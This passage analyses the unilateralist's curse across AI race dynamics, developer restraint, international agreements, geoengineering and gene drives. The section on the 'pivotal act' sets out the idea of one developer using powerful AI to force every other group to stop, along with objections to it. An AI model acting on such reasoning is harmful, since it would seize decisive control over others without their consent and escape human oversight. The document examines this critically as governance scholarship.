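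Firms that care only about profit can also restrain themselves if the danger is great enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader stops to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can be stable.

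Firms that honestly underestimate the danger will race in conditions where equally selfish but better informed firms would stop, so sharing evidence about risk can help even when nobody is altruistic. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems, since a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models an AI race as a game. In a simple version, two players each commit to safe or unsafe development. If the maximum risk of disaster is below about 51 per cent, the only stable outcome is for both to choose unsafe development. Above about 92 per cent, the only stable outcome is for both to choose safe development, and between those levels both outcomes are stable. In the experiment, players turned to unsafe development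 when they fell behind, so a developer's willingness to take risks may depend more on its place in the race than on its general outlook.

### Rival states

Two countries racing to build powerful AI could be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, or a trust dilemma, where each would prefer that both held back and races only because it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give its owner military dominance, rivals might go to war to stop it from being built, the owner might lose control of it, and whoever commanded it might become too powerful for a democracy to restrain. States that understood these risks would want an agreement, provided they could check that the other side was keeping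 it.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and find that whether two states race depends on how bad a loss of control would be compared with the gain from winning. If losing control would be bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If they fear losing control less than losing the race, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In another case, the leader is far enough ahead to pause, but the laggard sees the pause as its chance to overtake.

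States may misjudge each other's intentions as well as the technology. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that races because it believes China is racing is honestly mistaken, though its belief may become true once China reacts.

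### What one developer's restraint can achieve

In 2026, AI developers began to talk openly about slowing down. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It described intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several other American AI companies soon supported him.

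In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be sold safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates had spoken to Axios. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would not settle whether to build the models, because an unreleased model can still help build its successor and thieves can still try to steal it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

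Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims match its developers' intentions) and better protect its weights. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

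The AI Futures Project thought the delay much less substantial. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the project's modelling suggests the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this slightly too low. Anthropic had put off one training run but continued its other research. The estimate measures only how much the delay slows dangerous capabilities, which wasn't its main purpose. If six weeks of security work keeps the weights from even one group that would have misused them, the delay will have done more good than the estimate measures.

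Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the inadequacy of 14 days nearly left him speechless.

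In the example of five developers who each hold back with probability 0.8, making one of them certain to hold back raises the chance of a complete halt only from 33 to 41 per cent. If that developer also published its reasons, and these persuaded each of the other four to hold back with probability 0.9, the chance would rise to 66 per cent. A developer that stops without explaining itself loses most of that benefit, because its rivals can't tell whether it saw a danger or ran short of chips.

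The same lesson applies to self-interested labs in Gan's model. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down only partly, cutting the share of computing power they devote to such research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. That is a large benefit if the starting assumptions are anywhere near right, but the world would still be in great danger, and the restrained lab would have given up most of its chance at the prize.

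Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if Lifland is right, neither a single American company nor the whole American industry can gain enough time without an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an agreement. If none were possible, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

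### The pivotal act

Some people concluded years ago that voluntary restraint would fail and that one group would eventually have to make everyone else stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls this a "pivotal act", a single use of powerful AI that prevents other people from building AI that would destroy the world.

His fullest statement of the case is *AGI Ruin*, a post from June 2022. He argued that developers can't simply agree not to build dangerous AI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and knowledge of how to use them keeps spreading. He expected that about two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, and that weaker groups would follow. He thought that if all the leading developers held back together, they would only postpone the disaster, and someone would have to use the delay to build a system they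 could control and use it to end the danger. He also thought that any action mild enough to be safe and popular would be too weak to work.

A halt works only if every developer holds back, and this becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If each of twenty developers independently holds back with probability 0.8, all of them do so only about 1 per cent of the time. Even if that probability is 0.99, the chance that all hold back drops below half once there are about seventy developers. A norm that holds among five companies will not hold for long if hundreds of groups can eventually do what those companies can.

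That April, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, had already published an objection to the idea. He argued that merely intending to carry out such an act does harm. When other developers learn that a company hopes to shut them down by force, they have good reason to distrust it, hide their work and try to build powerful AI first. Critch also thought that supporters were too quick to conclude that, because somebody must stop dangerous projects, an AI developer must do it alone. A developer could instead show governments and the public convincing evidence of the danger and leave enforcement to them.

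Research on relations between states gives some support to Critch's first point. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what might happen if other countries came to fear that American AI would give the United States overwhelming power, though it does not discuss pivotal acts. Those countries might attack before that happened. Promises of good behavior would reassure them only partly, because an aggressive state could make the same promises until it was strong enough to break them, and sincere leaders might change their minds or lose office. A company that promised to use decisive power just once would be no easier to believe. It also couldn't expect rivals to see it as separate from its government, since Chinese military researchers have regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

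The unilateralist's curse is a further objection to pivotal acts. Any sufficiently advanced developer could undertake one, and would have to be right that others are about to cause a disaster, that it can control its own system, and that the act will work. If each of five developers had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the moment had come, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one did. The developer most likely to act would again be the one that most overestimated its rivals' recklessness and its own competence.

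Critch's alternative depends on governments acting in time, which is the weakest part of his case. The United States took until July 2026 to bar federal funding for the most dangerous work on pathogens, more than six years after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. But a slow government is a reason to start warning it early, and Yudkowsky has since done so himself. In an article for *Time* in March 2023, he called for governments to halt large training runs worldwide and to enforce the halt. He and Critch still differ about a good deal, but both now want the stopping to come from states and not from a laboratory. (Whether a developer could ever have the right to stop everyone else is a separate matter from whether it would judge well.)

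### Deciding together

A government that can block a developer's plans adds a second judgment to the developer's own. In the example of five developers, a reviewer who independently caught 80 per cent of the mistaken decisions to continue would raise the chance that nobody goes ahead from 33 to 82 per cent. Amodei has proposed giving the government such a power over both training and release. Lifland supports it despite expecting many disputed rulings, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest. However, no government can review another country's developers, and a single reviewer with a blind spot will make the same mistake about all five.

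American policy has so far relied on companies to check themselves. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

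Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Gan's model, labs respond to better audits by racing harder, not by putting more effort into safety. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. With a common speed limit as well, it would fall to about 4 per cent.

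The French president's office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The text, which the Dutch government also published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no country, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. The signatories promised to build shutdown mechanisms, share alerts about serious incidents, and allow outside testing "where appropriate". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the agreement is weak because it sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

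Sharing alerts is an improvement, because a developer that learns of a rival's near miss can correct its own estimate of the danger. But the Paris Call does not commit anyone to a halt, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Even if every company that signed were certain to honour a halt, and Google and Meta were the only others that mattered, the halt would succeed 64 per cent of the time if each of those two independently held back with probability 0.8. Chinese developers would lower that further.

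Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed to a larger group, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The United Nations has the advantage of including both the United States and China, although each can veto a Security Council resolution. It may also be too slow. In the scenario that Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project, racing labs take only a year and a half to get from automating their own engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field.

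## Who belongs to the deciding group

A group that wants to vote on an initiative must first settle who votes. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the deciding group (the people whose views count) should be everyone capable of undertaking the initiative. They also mention two alternatives, everyone competent to judge it and everyone it would affect, and leave the choice open.

In one example, three actors are able to carry out an initiative that would affect millions of people. The three vote two to one in favor, although almost everyone else thinks the initiative would be harmful. The vote avoids the unilateralist's curse, but two people still overrule millions. If those millions know the facts and judge independently, their opposition is also strong evidence that the two are wrong. Their opposition is weaker evidence if they know little about the subject, but they can still object that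 nobody asked them.

### Voters who can act

A vote limited to those able to act also leaves out people who could have gained that ability but chose not to. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this skews the result towards action, because those who thought the initiative was a bad idea stopped developing the means to carry it out.

The skew can be very large. Suppose twenty nations consider building aircraft to cool the planet. The programme's true value is −1, and only nations that estimate it above zero build the aircraft. On average, about three will. If those three then vote on whether to use their aircraft, and have learned nothing new, they will approve unanimously. A vote among all twenty would approve the programme about once in 15,000 times. Real builders would learn something during the work, and some might change their minds, but they would also have money and reputations invested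 in going ahead.

Since 1959, the countries making decisions about Antarctica have been roughly those able to operate there. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, report that the twelve countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty had all shown they could run research stations and expeditions on the continent. Another 46 countries joined later, but only 17 of them gained a say in decisions, by doing substantial research there. This rule is easy to apply, and Bostrom and colleagues see the same advantage in a vote among those capable of acting.

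A rule that gives votes only to those able to act gives outsiders a reason to acquire that ability. The Soviet Union did very little Antarctic research until the continent's future became an international issue in the 1950s. The additional research was harmless, but a country that wanted a vote on a dangerous virus would have to learn how to make the virus.

Actors capable of acting alone might deserve to lose their votes if they won't accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each carry out a geoengineering project, a deliberate large-scale change to the climate. Four agree to hold a majority vote and accept the result. The fifth wants to vote too, but will go ahead whatever the outcome. The four are giving up some freedom to decide, so it seems unfair for the fifth to influence them without doing the same. Excluding it might also encourage nations to accept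 the result when they lose.

The fairness argument is reasonable, but excluding the fifth nation would change less than it seems. Suppose approval takes three votes, with or without the fifth nation. If the fifth is in favour, the project happens whatever the group decides. If it is against, the project needs three of the other four votes whether the fifth takes part or not. Exclusion therefore doesn't change how often a harmful project goes ahead. The fifth nation loses only the chance to claim the group's approval, and that loss won't deter it much unless the others can also withhold something it needs, such as airfields.

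### Voters who can judge

Limiting the vote to competent people would keep out those who know nothing about the subject, and a large electorate doesn't reliably make up for poor information. If 1,001 voters judge independently and each is right 52 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 10 per cent if each voter is right only 48 per cent of the time. The majority of five independent experts who are each right 84 per cent of the time is right about 97 per cent of the time.

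Choosing the experts is difficult because the people best placed to test competence in a field usually work in it, and they may well recognize competence most easily in colleagues who think as they do. Bostrom and colleagues say that a majority vote tends to reduce bias if the members' biases are at least partly independent. If the members all lean the same way, a vote can make things worse.

If five people consider an initiative worth −1, and their estimates combine independent errors that follow the standard bell curve with a shared bias of +1.5, those estimates centre on +0.5. Each person then wrongly approves the initiative 69 per cent of the time, and the majority does so 83 per cent of the time. Pooling their estimates is slightly worse, at 87 per cent, because averaging removes the independent errors that sometimes led someone to the right answer. With 101 people, the majority is practically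 certain to be wrong.

The members would have little warning. About half the time, at least four of the five would vote in favour, which would look to them like strong agreement. Replacing some of them with people who don't share the bias helps a great deal:

| Members of the five who share the bias | Majority wrongly approves |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 1 | 9% |
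| 0 | 3% |

Three people without the bias, voting by themselves, would be wrong only 7 per cent of the time. They would decide far better than 101 people with the bias, so a group's independence matters more than its size.

People mostly join a field because they think its work is worthwhile, so they can share a bias without bad faith or bad science. In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The field was deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. But hundreds of researchers had signed an earlier call to end public funding for research on solar geoengineering, and people with that view had less reason to attend. Even a large majority in a vote on developing the technology would have been fairly weak evidence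 of whether it was a good idea if only the attendees, or only the signatories, had voted.

### Everyone affected

A maxim from Roman law holds that what touches everyone needs everyone's approval. Under the modern version, which political theorists call the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is good for. People want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are likely to be subject to forces they can't control.

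Many theories of democracy instead start from a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory, as Fung and Gray observe in their introduction to a volume on the principle. Under those theories, an Indian farmer would have no vote on an American programme that might change the monsoon.

Robert Goodin's 2007 article *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, one of the main texts, starts from the problem that a democracy needs to know who its voters are before it can vote on anything, including on who its voters are. One option is to include everyone whom the laws bind, which Goodin notes would take in some foreigners living abroad. This rule would also leave out most of the people with a complaint in a unilateralist situation. For example, a country that cools the planet changes the weather for people abroad who aren't bound by its laws.

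Giving a vote to everyone affected is also circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Suppose that cooling the tropics would change Indian harvests and cooling only the Arctic would not. Nobody could tell whether Indian farmers were entitled to vote on which region to cool until the vote was over. Goodin avoids this by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

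*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose. That is a serious problem for a town or a country, which needs some boundary, but less serious for global risks. A pandemic virus could reach anyone, so the principle clearly implies that everyone should have a say.

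Nobody can act on that answer. A virologist with a dangerous result can't ask eight billion people whether to publish it without revealing it. Even a small risk can also make the group much larger. The method for making horsepox mainly concerns vaccine developers unless somebody uses it to make smallpox, in which case it concerns everyone. Whether the paper needed the world's approval therefore depends on how likely misuse was, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

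Theorists also disagree about how much each person's vote should count. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* describes one view that gives everyone affected an equal chance to take part, and another that gives people influence in proportion to their stakes. He thinks the second fits better if the purpose of democracy is to add up interests. Suppose an initiative would gain 90 people one unit each and lose ten people ten units each. It would do slightly more harm than good, yet it would pass by 90 to 10 if votes counted equally, and fail by 100 to 90 if they were weighted by stakes.

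Weighting votes by stakes would protect a minority that stands to lose a great deal, but someone has to measure those stakes, and nobody can yet do this well for geoengineering. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, reports that climate models disagree about how rainfall would respond in some regions, including whether it would rise or fall. A country in one of these regions can't tell which way to vote or how many votes it should have.

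Future people have no vote, though they may have the most at stake. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) cites calculations that if all carbon dioxide emissions suddenly stopped, about 70 per cent of the peak rise in concentration above pre-industrial levels would remain after a century, and about 40 per cent after a thousand years. Reflecting sunlight removes none of that gas, so a cooling programme might have to run for generations. People who never chose it would have to continue it or face the warming it had held back.

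Refusing to cool the planet also commits future people to living on a hotter one. Somebody could vote on their behalf but would have to guess what they want, much as Ellsberg would have had to guess how his peers would vote.

### The country that wants the most cooling

Bostrom and colleagues' twenty-nation example involves sulfate spraying, the most widely discussed form of geoengineering. The particles cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight, as volcanic particles do. Weitzman notes that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo lowered the average surface temperature by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two.

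Deferring to national law leaves the curse in place between nations, and careful procedures within each nation only reduce it. Suppose ten nations each consult five independent advisers and follow the majority, which wrongly approves a programme worth −1 about 3 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one nation goes ahead is then 27 per cent, rising to 47 per cent with twenty nations.

The problem can also appear within a country. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) reports that many US state legislatures introduced bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate solar geoengineering and outdoor research on it. A state that passes a ban can keep aircraft from spraying over its own territory, but particles sprayed over a neighbouring state will still drift in.

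These examples involve mistakes about a single yes-or-no question. Nations may also know exactly how much they want to cool the planet, but want different amounts. Weitzman calls this a "free-driver" problem, in contrast to the free-rider problem, in which countries leave others to pay for cutting emissions. Cooling is so cheap that each country can in effect choose any level for the whole world. If nobody can easily undo it, the country that wants the most cooling sets the level and everyone else gets more than they wanted.

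To find a better level, Weitzman assumes that each unit of cooling beyond what a person wants costs that person λ, and each unit short of it costs 1 − λ. Let F(y) be the share of the world's people who want cooling of y or less. A small increase from y hurts those people by λ each and helps everyone else by 1 − λ each. At the best level, the harm and the benefit balance:

λF(y) = (1 − λ)(1 − F(y)), which simplifies to F(y) = 1 − λ

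Weitzman proposes setting λ at 3/4, so that too much cooling counts as three times as bad as too little. The best level of cooling is then the one at which a quarter of people want that much or less. He admits that the choice of 3/4 is somewhat arbitrary.

The main result of his paper is that countries can find this level by voting, without anyone calculating it. Each country gets votes in proportion to its population. Increasing the cooling requires at least three-quarters of the votes, while decreasing it requires only a quarter.

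Suppose ten equally populous countries want different amounts of cooling, the first 0.1 degrees, the second 0.2, and so on up to 1 degree. Without any rule, the country that wants the most cooling decides, and the world gets 1 degree. Under Weitzman's rule it gets 0.3, because eight of the ten countries support going from 0.2 to 0.3 but only seven support going on to 0.4. With his penalties, and counting each country once, the total loss is about 0.9 at 0.3 degrees, 1.4 with no cooling, and 3.4 at 1 degree, so letting the country that wants the most decide is far worse here than doing nothing.

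A vote can therefore handle differences in preference as well as errors. But the three-quarters rule brings back a mild form of the spoiler case, because just over a quarter of the votes could stop additional cooling even if Bangladesh were flooding or Indian harvests were failing. Weitzman thinks this sort of emergency might lead a country to act alone.

Population weights also make it hard to recruit the countries the plan most needs. China and India together have about 35 per cent of the world's people, so they could jointly block any increase or force a reduction. The United States has about 4 per cent. A country that can cool the planet by itself has little apparent reason to accept so small a share of the votes, and Weitzman says he has no good answer to why countries would join. He does think a vote on cooling might be slightly easier to arrange than a deal on emissions, because countries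 wouldn't first have to agree on who pays.

The plan also assumes that the citizens of each country all want the same thing. Governments would cast the votes, and some represent their people poorly. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, Christiano (2015) treats state consent as the main basis for legitimate international law, since states are the largest institutions that people can hold directly to account. But he adds that states must represent their people, and that powerful states must not use their wealth or armies to get their way in negotiations.

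### Ten countries or two

Horton and colleagues question how many countries could act alone. They consider a programme that would cool the planet by 1 degree by 2050, which they think would be unwise. It would cost tens of billions of dollars a year and require perhaps several hundred specially designed aircraft, none of which exist yet. They find that about ten countries could build such a fleet. A billionaire could not, because the few companies able to design the aircraft depend on their governments.

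Of these ten, they argue, only the United States and China could go ahead despite strong opposition. If India tried, for example, China could cut off the ingredients that India's pharmaceutical industry depends on. If that is right, the twenty-nation example greatly exaggerates the danger. With two actors, the chance that at least one wrongly undertakes a programme worth −1 is 29 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for twenty. The argument also supports Armstrong's view that a lone city is very unlikely to cool the planet.

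The risk is smaller, but two governments decide for everyone. Horton and colleagues accept that this would further disempower the countries that have contributed least to climate change and will suffer most from it. They suggest that rivalry might help if the United States and China competed for other countries' support by binding themselves to institutions in which those countries had a real say.

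A Cold War episode suggests how much of a say that might be. In the early 1960s the US military planned to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers objected, and the Soviet Union proposed that other states should in effect be able to veto such experiments. The United States refused and successfully released the needles in May 1963. Both countries later accepted a French compromise, which obliges states to consult others before an experiment of this kind but gives those states no veto. No state has ever formally invoked this rule.

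The two superpowers eventually stopped other countries from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They signed a ban in 1963 that France and China refused to join. France announced in 1974 that it would move its tests underground, and China did so in 1980. A cooling programme could lower temperatures within months, so pressure that takes a decade to work might come too late.

Horton and colleagues also limit their claim to large, rapid programmes. All ten countries could start a smaller one and argue that it fell below international law's threshold of significant harm across borders. The superpowers might not care enough to stop it, and once it was running, other governments might change their positions. The curse is therefore more likely to affect the decision to begin than the decision to cool the planet by a whole degree. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*,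 explore an even more dispersed version, with private groups releasing particles from many small high-altitude balloons.

Climate researchers seem more worried than Horton and colleagues. According to HeraldNet's *‘Dimming’ the sun is a bad idea; tech bros make it worse*, two-thirds of those polled by *New Scientist* expect somebody to attempt large-scale solar geoengineering by 2100, and more than half think a "rogue actor" will drive it. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because the poll counts countries acting alone as rogue actors, which would include the United States or China.

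### Companies and governments in 2026

No international body has decided who may cool the planet. Lazard reports that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither.

Companies are going ahead with the technology in the meantime. Stardust, a start-up, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as its customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Selling only to governments would let them decide whether to deploy the particles, which is better than leaving that decision to the company's investors. But the company would have a strong incentive to look for the most willing government, and it could supply countries that would never have developed their own particles.

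*Weather sovereignty* (Kelkar, 2026) describes some Americans in policy debates who treat the ability to change the climate as a matter of national security and don't want to leave it to rivals. A report from the American Council for Capital Formation, led by a former climate adviser to President Trump, makes a similar case for American leadership in research and regulation, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (2026). If Chinese officials reason in the same way, both countries could acquire fleets of aircraft that neither would have built if it weren't worried about the other. If those able to act later held a vote, the voters would be two governments that had already paid for their aircraft.

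Other efforts focus on experts and the people affected. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) presents a programme of 45 research activities to determine whether anyone could ever use sunlight reflection responsibly. The results should make everyone's estimates more accurate and so reduce the risk that one country acts on a mistake, but they can't settle how to weigh rainfall in one region against heat in another. The UN human rights office invited submissions, due by the end of April 2026, on how climate technologies, including geoengineering, might affect human rights. Governments and campaign groups can respond much more easily than farmers whose rainfall might change.

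## Whether avoiding the curse gives a group the right to act

A group that avoids the unilateralist's curse makes fewer mistakes, but it may still have no right to make irreversible choices for other people. For example, letting the tallest person able to undertake an initiative decide alone removes the curse in the model, but nobody thinks that height confers authority.

A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. Scientists might use one to make wild mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. Bostrom and colleagues mention gene drives as a technology prone to unilateral action, since one team could release an altered organism or publish the method regardless of what other scientists thought. The risks include damage to genetic diversity and deliberate sabotage.

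Suppose five laboratories could each release such a mosquito, and their directors agree beforehand to let the tallest of them decide. Each director then has a reason to respect the result, because each promised to. But the people who live among the mosquitoes weren't part of that agreement, and the directors can't consent for them.

Removing the bias, or even every error, is not enough for legitimacy. If the tallest director were never wrong, the residents could still complain that she hadn't asked them, much as a patient can complain about a surgeon who performs the right operation without consent.

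### Authority that comes from deciding well

On some theories, deciding well supports a claim to authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of this kind in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that one party normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying the first than by relying on their own judgment. A hiker crossing a glacier, for example, should obey a guide because the hiker wants to get across alive and the guide knows where the crevasses are.

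The tallest-decides rule does badly on this test. Suppose good releases worth +1 and bad ones worth −1 are equally common, and the other shorter directors obey the rule. A shorter director who also obeys can expect a gain of 0.34 per initiative. If she overrides the tallest director's refusals whenever her own evidence is strong enough, the expected gain rises to about 0.37. She serves the common good slightly better by disobeying, so Raz's argument gives her no reason to obey.

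A majority vote does much better. It is wrong far less often than any one director, and letting a director override it on strong evidence hardly improves decisions. On Raz's account, the vote therefore has a real claim to the directors' obedience, even if one of them is sure it went the wrong way. The claim is weaker for a director with exceptionally good judgment. If her errors were a third the size of her colleagues', she would wrongly favour a release worth −1 about once in 740 cases, and the majority would do so about ten times as often.

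All this concerns any duty the directors have to follow the vote. The residents are not asked to obey it, but they have to live with the mosquitoes. Christiano points out that a legitimate authority can sometimes permit people to impose burdens they would otherwise have no right to impose, which makes the action rightful even when the choice is controversial. The directors' vote could grant such permission only if it had authority over the people who would bear the burdens, and it is hard to see where that authority would come from.

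The principle of conformity is therefore easiest to defend when it leads people to do less, because nobody needs a right to rule to keep a mosquito in its cage. Where no global institution could stop a release, the directors' self-restraint may be the only protection the residents have. Christiano accepts that an institution can gain some legitimacy if it is reasonably effective at bringing about morally desirable action and its effectiveness depends on people complying. An agreement among laboratories to respect one another's votes could qualify, and a laboratory that kept to it would have a better claim to be acting properly than one that ignored everyone else.

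### Authority that comes from equal standing

Christiano gives more weight to whether people have an equal voice in the arrangements they live under. He calls a decision process legitimate when it can create "content-independent" duties, which people have because of a decision's source, not its content. For example, someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch has a duty to go because they promised, even though they had no duty to have lunch before.

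Accuracy alone doesn't create duties of this kind. If the directors are usually right, the residents have good reason to listen to them, but that doesn't oblige the residents to put up with the result in the few cases where a bad proposal wins the vote.

Christiano also thinks that, in the simplest case, an agreement between individuals is fair only if both sides have equal access to the information relevant to their interests and an equal opportunity to refuse. A gene drive makes both conditions difficult to meet, because the residents know much less than the laboratory and anyone who refuses will be bitten by the same mosquitoes as everyone else.

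In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better doesn't entitle people to be in charge. He thinks a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, and that people can reasonably reject someone else's claim to expertise. But he doesn't think fairness is enough either. Choosing one decision-maker by lot from all eight billion people would treat everyone equally and remove the curse, yet hardly anyone would want to settle the release of a gene drive that way. Estlund defends democracy as both generally acceptable and better than chance at reaching good decisions.

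On this view, reducing error helps give a procedure authority but is not enough on its own. However, the acceptability requirement depends on somebody deciding which objections are qualified, and a laboratory that could dismiss every opponent as unreasonable would easily satisfy it.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that even a superintelligent AI that could predict every response to its own deployment could not legitimately impose the best outcome by itself. In an open society, people affected by an important decision must be able to contribute what they know, contest the result and demand a justification. Trivedi and colleagues treat these requirements as conditions any solution must meet, so efficiency can't outweigh them.

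They give three reasons. People reasonably disagree about values, and any objective a system pursues favours some values over others. People's preferences also change as they use a system, so it may be satisfying wants that it helped to create. And people tend to resist or withdraw from an arrangement they come to see as illegitimate, which can destroy the cooperation it depended on.

The disagreement about values is the most persuasive of these, and it applies equally to the infallible laboratory director. Some residents might accept a small ecological risk to save children from malaria while others would not, and no prediction of the mosquito's effects can settle whose view should prevail. The idea of an absolute limit is harder to accept. If one laboratory had the only means of stopping a plague and two days to use it, few people would want it to wait for a hearing.

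### Holding back is also a choice

A group that wants to follow the principle of conformity must first settle who belongs to it and recognize that it is in a unilateralist situation, which is easy to miss. Suppose five actors would each use the careful threshold of 1.13, but each fails to notice the situation one time in five and behaves naively. The chance that at least one of them undertakes an initiative worth −1 then rises from 8 to about 21 per cent.

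The actors also have to decide what happens if they can't agree. Bostrom and colleagues present refusing to ratify a treaty and vetoing a resolution as ways of spoiling an initiative, but whether a veto stops something or keeps it going depends on the default. *The Contingent Legitimacy of Multilateralism* (Keohane 2006) describes how United Nations sanctions on Iraq continued for years in the 1990s although most members of the Security Council no longer supported them. Ending them required a new resolution, which the United States and Britain could veto, so new information about the suffering of Iraqi civilians wasn't enough to end them. If the sanctions had expired unless the Council renewed them, any permanent member could have ended them by vetoing the renewal.

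With the usual errors, the choice of default completely reverses the results for five members who each have a veto:

| Rule for a measure already in force | Harmful measure (−1) stays | Good measure (+1) ends |
|---|---|---|
| It continues unless all five agree to end it | 58% | about 0.01% |
| It ends unless all five agree to continue it | about 0.01% | 58% |

The members and their judgment are the same in both rows, so whoever sets the default has more influence over the outcome than any of the voters. If the group chooses the default itself, it needs a rule for choosing, and that rule needs a default too.

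Doing nothing, which people often assume is the neutral default, can also be a decision made for others. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people each year, most of them young children. A small group that kept a safe gene drive against it out of use would be deciding for all of them, with no more authorization than a laboratory that released a dangerous one.

Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. This may excuse a laboratory that declines to release its own mosquitoes, but not someone who stops another laboratory's release by destroying its mosquitoes or frightening away its funders. Such a person interferes with a rescue, which most people judge much more harshly than failing to attempt one.

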